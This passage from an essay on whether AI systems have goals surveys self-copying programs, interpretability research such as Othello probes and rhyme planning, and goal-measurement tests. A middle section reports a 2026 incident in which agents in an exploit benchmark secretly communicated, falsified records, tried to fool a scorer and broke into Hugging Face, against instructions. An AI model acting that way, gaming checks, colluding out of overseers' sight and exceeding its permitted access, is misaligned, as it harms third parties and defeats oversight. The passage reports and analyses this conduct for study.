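At first, most programs did little. But in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves onto their partners took over the pool within 16,000 rounds. The standard version also changed a few characters at random, but takeovers were about as common without these mutations. Takeovers happened within the first 128 rounds in only 3 in 1,000 runs, so self-copying programs were rarely there from the start.

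The result depended on the language. In a version of the Forth language, a single instruction can copy itself onto the other program, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has just one instruction, the team never saw a takeover. The shortest self-copying program they could write in it was 60 characters long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

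*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the Google team's programs with those in Barricelli's earlier experiments, where self-copying structures also arose from simple local rules without anyone designing them.

A follow-up from the same team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), made the result less mysterious. In 2024, the researchers had noticed self-copying programs only once the programs had taken over. This time they used a detector that could recognise a single one. With programs interacting as before, the first appeared after about 5 million tests on average. When the researchers generated random programs that never interacted, it took about 29 million tests, but only about 450,000 when they chose a mix of characters in which half were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying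 programs, though they need it to spread.

The successful programs run a loop that copies one character at a time. They do this whatever their partner contains, so they don't need any information about it. About half the time, a self-copying program ends up second in the pair, where its partner may destroy it, and it does nothing to prevent this. If something blocks the copying, it has no other method to try. We can predict what such a program will do just as well by saying that it copies itself as by saying that it wants to.

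Teleosemantics supports a more generous description of self-copying programs. Later copies exist because earlier ones copied themselves, so copying is their function, and no human chose it. But a thing can have a function without any desire to perform it, as a heart does when it pumps blood.

The experimenters chose a language with instructions for copying and hoped for self-copying programs, but that didn't give the programs an aim, just as someone who digs a pond and hopes for frogs doesn't give the frogs their appetite for flies. The pool comes close to meeting half of the fifth sense, because no human supplied an aim for the programs, but there is no evidence that they have one. Those who reserve goals for living things would add that the computer keeps the programs in existence and the programs do nothing to maintain it.

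More complicated relationships can develop once copying is common. In 1990, Tom Ray started a system called Tierra with a self-copying program he wrote by hand. Shorter programs soon evolved that had no copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved that took processing time from these parasites. A parasite finds the code it needs in a neighbour by matching a pattern, so unlike the Google team's programs, it responds to something outside itself. That is a step towards having states about the world, but each parasite still has just one way of getting copied.

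### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had many ways to reach their goal. OpenAI was testing them on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve some data as proof. The instructions prohibited any other method. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

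Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and records from the agents.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They usually began looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject answers they had got by cheating.

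Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool this scorer. They tried to substitute easier targets, falsify the records of what they had done, and find out how the scoring worked. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI wasn't checking the records for this, and they could have passed just by handing in the data.

METR concluded from the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote out before acting that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help with cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents'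 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or get access to shared equipment, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

These motives are uncertain. The records were so long that the investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes and often sided with the agents they were reading about. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what causes it to act.

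But the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. When one way of fooling the scorer failed, they tried others. One agent that had given out many of the assignments hoped that Hugging Face's computers would turn out to be connected to the tests. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have just stopped running. A goal of passing the tests would explain both the persistence and the loss of interest. Unlike the evolved program that deleted the answer files, the agents worked out in advance that interfering with the scoring would help them.

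The incident therefore includes sub-goals nobody asked for and acts that broke instructions. It is less clear how much of it anyone could have foreseen. Agents had been exchanging messages without authorisation during training since May, though OpenAI presumably didn't expect them to attack another company. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

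### What the agents wanted in the end

A reader commenting on an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so. This is the most deflationary explanation that still gives the agents goals. If it is right, their final goal was the one people had set them, or at least the score used to measure it.

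Wanting to pass their own tests explains most of what the agents did, but it doesn't obviously explain why some took risks for the others. These agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, such as disabling the program they were supposed to break into, so that the rest could learn from the result.

Agents were easier to recruit when they had little to lose, either because they had used up most of their time or because they had already seen the data in a way they thought would disqualify them. That explains why an agent might agree to help, but not what it hoped to gain. Requests from other agents may have worked like instructions, which these models learn to follow. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have learned a general habit of helping. The most generous reading is that they had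 come to want other agents to succeed, and not just because it was useful to them.

METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Researchers could test them by putting an agent in the same position and convincing it that nobody would check its record. If it handed in the data and stopped, it probably wanted only to pass. If it stayed to help the others, without being told to and with nothing to gain, that would be some evidence that it wanted them to pass too.

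### Which senses the cases establish

| Case | 1. Nobody wrote the step | 2. Nobody foresaw the outcome | 3. Nobody asked for the sub-goal | 4. It went against instructions | 5. No human stands behind the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | Yes | Yes | No sub-goal | No | No, Sims chose the score |
| GenProg's empty list and deleted files | Yes | Yes | No sub-goal | No | No, people wrote the tests |
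| Organisms that stopped copying when tested | Yes | Yes | A function, but probably not a goal | No, they had no instructions | Probably no goal |
| Clustering in sorted lists | Yes | Yes | No, it served nothing further | No | No human, but probably no goal |
| Self-copying programs | Yes | Partly, since the researchers hoped for them | No sub-goal | No | No human, but probably no goal |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Yes | Probably, for the attack | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

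Computers have taken steps that nobody programmed and produced results that nobody foresaw. The Hugging Face agents also violated their instructions and pursued sub-goals that nobody asked for, at least in the intentional stance's sense of "goal". Searle would deny that they literally had goals, but he would have to say the same if they had done exactly what OpenAI wanted.

A final goal with no human behind it is harder to establish, because one must show both that the system has a goal and that no human supplied it. Nobody gave a goal to the programs in the self-copying pool, but there is little sign that they have one. The Hugging Face agents behaved much as if they had goals, but people had trained them and set their tasks. Neither case meets both conditions, perhaps because systems that can pursue a goal in many different ways are expensive to build, and people usually build them to do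 something.

Even if the agents really had come to want one another to succeed, this would be a weak example of a goal that came from no human. OpenAI had rewarded agents for collaborating in some cases, and wanting other agents to succeed is quite close to that. Some people would say the goal came from OpenAI simply because its training produced it, but it would be more reasonable to ask how close the goal is to what people rewarded. If producing a goal through training were enough, every goal that training could produce would come from people, including one they had tried to prevent, and the question would be settled by definition.

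It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a goal is final. An agent that helps others because it expects help in return may act just like one that wants them to succeed, as long as it benefits from helping. Researchers can tell the two apart only by removing that benefit, or by finding the state inside the model that leads it to help and seeing what that state depends on.

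## What has been found inside trained models

The states that lead to a model's behaviour are in one way easier to study than those in a brain, because researchers can read every number in a network as it runs and change any of them. It is hard to find out what, if anything, the numbers are about.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a language model gives directions in a city with one bridge, and researchers suspect that a pattern in its numbers represents whether the bridge is open. They would have good evidence for this if the pattern met four conditions:

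1. It tracks the bridge. The pattern differs between texts in which the bridge is open and texts in which it is closed.
2. The model uses it. Later steps in the calculation depend on the pattern.
3. It can be wrong. The pattern sometimes stands for "open" when the bridge is closed, and this explains why the model then sends people the wrong way.
4. Changing it has the effect that its content predicts. If researchers switch the pattern from "open" to "closed", the model recommends the ferry.

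Researchers test the first condition with a probe, a second, much simpler program. They run the model on many texts, record the numbers at one layer, and train the probe to work out from those numbers whether the bridge is open. If the probe is also right about new texts, the numbers carry that information, but the model may never use it.

To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to pause the calculation partway through, change the pattern, and let the calculation continue. Damaging almost any part of a network makes its answers worse, so a worse answer is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the model now avoids the bridge but still gives sensible directions to places on the near side of the river.

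A bank's computer also meets all four conditions. If someone changes a stored balance from £50 to £500, the cash machine lets the customer take out more, and the new balance is wrong. Meeting the conditions is therefore not enough to show that a state has original intentionality. But a programmer decided which of the bank's numbers would stand for the balance, whereas researchers have to discover what a trained network's states stand for, because nobody decided it.

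### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know where the discs are and their current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the kind behind language models on 20 million Othello games. Each game was only a list of moves, such as "D6", chosen at random from the legal ones. The network had to predict a legal next move without being given the rules or any information about a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorised games don't explain this accuracy,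 because another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games outside its training data.

The team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's numbers. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Probes of the same kind on an untrained network got about 26 per cent wrong. That is still better than always guessing "empty", which gives a 47 per cent error, because even a random network passes on some information about the moves. Only the improvement over the untrained network can therefore be credited to training.

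For the board-editing test, the team changed the network's state for a single square, for instance from white to black, while the network was computing its next move. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included counted as an error. Half the altered boards could never arise in a real game, so they could not have appeared in training.

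| Change to the board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a disc, possible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Colour of a disc, impossible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Colour of a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The last two rows come from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which also explained why simple probes had done poorly in the first experiment. Those probes, which only add up weighted numbers, had been wrong about more than 20 per cent of the squares, so Li and colleagues had used more complicated ones, which might compute part of the answer themselves. Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes were enough if the discs were labelled as belonging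 to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With the new labels, a simple probe classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with at most about 75 per cent using black and white.

This result counts against the suggestion that the board is only in the researchers' description, because they had expected the network to record colours and it used a different code. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they also learned the layout of the board and had very similar features for it.

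After an edit to its internal board state, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game but legal on the altered board. If the state's function is to track the real game, it is now wrong, and its specific errors explain which illegal moves the network predicts. The board state doesn't explain all of the network's predictions, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. It may be able to use a shortcut when few squares are empty. But editing the board state still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably uses both the shortcut and the board state.

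### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A state might guide one task well and be of little use for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by looking at how a trained network handles a new task after seeing only a little data. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to a new problem straight away, unlike someone who has only memorised the positions of the planets.

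They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a score above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is exact. The planets in the simulation obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

where *F* is the force between the planet and the sun, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers then gave the network a small amount of further training to predict the force. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a number proportional to a mass, and didn't include the distance at all. A program that received the true masses, positions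 and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

The same method gave disappointing results for Othello. One measure tests whether a network makes the same prediction for different games that lead to the same board. A network trained on Othello games scored 0.703, and a network not trained on them scored 0.708. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the same moves as the correct boards. The networks seemed to have recovered enough of the board for the task they had learned.

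These findings don't contradict the editing test. A typist can hit every letter without being able to draw the keyboard, and the network may likewise use its board state to choose moves without being able to use it for much else. That would make the state less like a belief, because a person who believes there is a white disc in the corner can use that belief to choose a move, count the discs or dispute the score.

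Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates themselves and added noise during training to make the networks more stable. A network that received the last 100 positions still didn't represent forces accurately, but a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from it almost perfectly. When a network received only the last two positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

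Liu and colleagues compare the first network to Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and the second to Newton. Their evidence comes from probes, which show that the networks contain the information but not that they use it. Kepler's thoughts were about planets even though he didn't know the law of gravitation, so a network's failure to learn that law shows only that its states aren't about gravity, not that they are about nothing. Training would not have favoured a state for force if the shape of the ellipse was enough to predict the next position, and in these experiments the networks given longer histories predicted better.

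### Rhymes chosen in advance

An intention has to guide action towards something that hasn't happened yet. Language models produce one token at a time, so it can seem that nothing inside them is directed at a later word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had guessed that Claude wrote rhyming verse word by word, without much forethought until it needed a rhyme.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a second network that imitates the model using parts that are easier to label, called features. They checked features by strengthening or suppressing them in the original model. For example, when the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active, although the prompt didn't contain the word "Texas". When the researchers replaced these with features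 for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

In the best-known case, the model was given a poem's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, the line ended with "jaguar".

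The team also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. A line about moonlight "illuminating the peaceful night" became one about the path of a lone white rabbit. The same kind of change, tested at other words in a poem, did not affect the ending. One of the lines they list as a success ends with "a timid hare", which suggests the feature may relate more to the animal than to the word, though a single line is weak evidence.

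The "rabbit" state does much of what an intention does. It is present before the action and affects the steps leading to it, and different poems lead up to the same last word in different ways. It is also a clear case of a sub-goal that nobody asked for, since the user wanted a rhyme but didn't choose the word. But it lasts for one line and serves a goal that came from the user.

How common such planning is remains less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter standard, counting a state as a plan only if it causes both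 the later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, as when a state for "accountant" makes the model write "an" first. In rhyming couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

### States that a model can put into words

People can usually say what they are thinking about, but for a long time no one could check whether a model's reports about itself had anything to do with its internal states. Some of these reports clearly don't. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Internally, one group of features had estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit.

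Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that do affect what a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to its internal numbers would make it more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts, so that it reflected a general tendency and not one particular sentence:

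*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>layer</sub>

Here *h* is the list of numbers at a given layer, and the fraction measures how much a small change at that layer alters the final layer. The resulting tool, called the Jacobian lens after the mathematical name for a table of such rates of change, turns a layer's numbers into a list of words that the model is disposed to say.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the list. When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The researchers then split the model's full pattern for a concept into the part that the lens picks up and the rest. Swapping the first part worked in 59 per cent of trials and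 swapping the rest in only 5 per cent, even though the first part made up just 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation.

The lens picks out whatever makes a model say a word, so changing those patterns would be expected to change what the model says. Tests in which the model never writes the word are more informative. In one, the researchers told the model to work out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven" as the model copied the word "crookedly". In another test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the lens showed the word "adjective" only if someone had asked what part of speech came next. The model can therefore use information that isn't in this reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model could still write fluently when they suppressed the whole set of patterns,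 but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers compare the set to a "global workspace", a term from a theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture, in which signals loop back, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. The lens covers only concepts that a single token can express. The researchers did this work on the company's own models, although they have published readings for open models that others can examine. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the paper was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions.

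In a model that the team had trained to write malicious code, the lens also picked up "secretly" and "trick", which suggest bad intentions. This could be a useful warning, but the same words could also appear in a model that is looking out for a trick rather than planning one. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what role the state plays as well as which word goes with it.

### Scoring goals from the outside

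Other researchers have tried to measure a model's goals without examining its internals. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They measured how well each model did on parts of a task, estimated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. The tasks required models to gather information, put in effort and carry out a plan.

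Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 60 centimetres, and the model's ability to measure and stack blocks should allow it to reach 100. If it stops at 80, it has made half of the possible improvement, so a simple score of this kind would be

(80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.5

Everitt and colleagues found that most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not use their abilities fully, and that the models were fairly consistent from task to task. Prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The method was designed to measure use of ability separately from success at the tasks, and the two did differ, since a strong model can stop early while a weak one uses all the ability it has.

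Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader Functional Intentionality Test. By "intentionality" they mean something close to acting with intention, not aboutness. An evaluator would give a system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** its behaviour centres on a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
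- **Volition:** it starts actions of its own, beyond following prompts.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit its ends.

The average determines a level from 0 to 4. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imaginary system for drafting contracts would average about 3.0 and so reach level 3. They intend the levels as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, but say that nobody has yet validated the test and that systems might fake the right behaviour during testing. Averaging also allows a system with no points for purpose and full points for everything else to reach level 3, with an average of 3.2, even though that level is for persistent, self-directed pursuit of goals.

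Neither score can show whose goal a system is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues supplied the goals in their tasks, so an ideally obedient tool could also get a perfect score. A low score could mean that the model lacks persistence, is bad at combining skills it has separately, or is pursuing something else. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up all its replies, could do as well on a behavioural test as a system that plans.

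### Telling beliefs from desires

In 2025, Chalmers proposed a way to connect evidence from inside models with the ordinary vocabulary of belief and desire. Most research on the insides of models looks for concepts, such as rabbits or Texas, but people explain one another's actions by what they believe or want to be the case. Someone who believes that a door is open will behave differently from someone who wants it to be open, though both have the same door in mind. Chalmers calls for methods to identify such attitudes in an AI system, with the goal of "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant ones. He considers what probes, lists of features, a model's written reasoning and philosophical theories of how states get their content can contribute.

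Interventions could help to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose a robot has a state that represents the door as open. A belief should change when the robot's camera shows a closed door, whereas a desire should persist and lead the robot to open it. By this test, the Othello network's board state is more like a belief, because each new move updates it. The "rabbit" state is more like an intention, because the words change to fit it. A word in the Jacobian lens could be a belief, an intention, or neither.

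Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, thinks people should reserve words such as "belief", "desire" and "intention" for "carefully specified functional roles". In his view, language models have rich internal representations and can use information well, but lack human-like understanding and a unified set of beliefs or intentions. Their fluent writing tempts people to assume they have these too.

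This is good advice, and it is compatible with Chalmers's project, which can't succeed unless someone specifies the roles. Researchers have partly done so for the "rabbit" state. We can say that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit" if we mean that a state formed at the line break, shaped some of the following words and produced the last one. This doesn't imply that the model likes rabbits or will mention them in its next poem.

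### How the five views read the findings

Those who think machines only carry out human purposes can accept all of these results. People chose to train a network on Othello, and a user asked for the couplet. Researchers have found no final goal here that didn't come from a human. The code for the board is harder to explain on this view. Samuel said that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in, but the researchers who trained the Othello network had to run experiments to find out what was in it, and the first team looked for the wrong labels. More plausibly, the researchers supplied the task and training produced the code.

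Searle would say that swapping Texas for California only swaps one uninterpreted symbol for another, and that the man in the Chinese room could do it without having heard of either. No experiment of this kind could refute him, since each shows only how some numbers affect others. He could add that the Othello network's states are poorly grounded, because it received only lists of moves and its "board" could just as well be any other system with the same structure. But the findings are a real difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and for Keshet, who argue partly from the way models process tokens. A state for Texas directs the model's answer, and a state for "rabbit" shapes a line before the model writes it.

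On Dennett's view, the editing tests are about as good as evidence can be. Describing the network as believing there is a white disc in the corner predicts its moves, and is far shorter than listing its numbers. The orbit network is harder for him to accommodate, because someone who watched it predict planets might have credited it with knowing the law of gravitation and then been badly wrong about the next task. Dennett can reply that nobody needed to ascribe the law to predict its behaviour, and that the new task gives a reason to revise the ascription. That reply is fair, but it shows that many different beliefs can fit one kind of success. Similarly, the network's move in a late Othello position may not reveal whether it used the board or a shortcut. List's version of the stance handles this better because it lets evidence from inside the network overrule evidence from behaviour.

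Teleosemantics fits the findings most closely. Training kept the board state because tracking the board helped the network predict legal moves, so when researchers edit the state, it misrepresents the game. Teleosemantics can also account for the impossible boards. No such board played a part in training, but the state for each square did, and new combinations of these states can have content, as new sentences do. Vafa and colleagues raise a more serious problem. If training kept only those differences between boards that affect which moves are legal, the state may be about legal moves and not about discs. This is the same dispute as the one about the frog, and researchers have not settled it even though they know every number in the network.

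Those who reserve goals for living things can point out that none of these networks had anything at stake. An edited board is wrong only by the rules people set for the game, and an illegal move does the network no harm. But some of them also say that meaning itself comes from need, as sugar means food to a bacterium, and they have to explain why describing the network's states by their content predicts so precisely what happens when someone alters them. They could answer that people supply the content, and that it is just a convenient way to keep track of the numbers. Or they could accept that a state can be about something without serving a need, and limit their claim to goals. The "rabbit" state might then be about rabbits, but the goal of writing a rhyme would still belong to the user.
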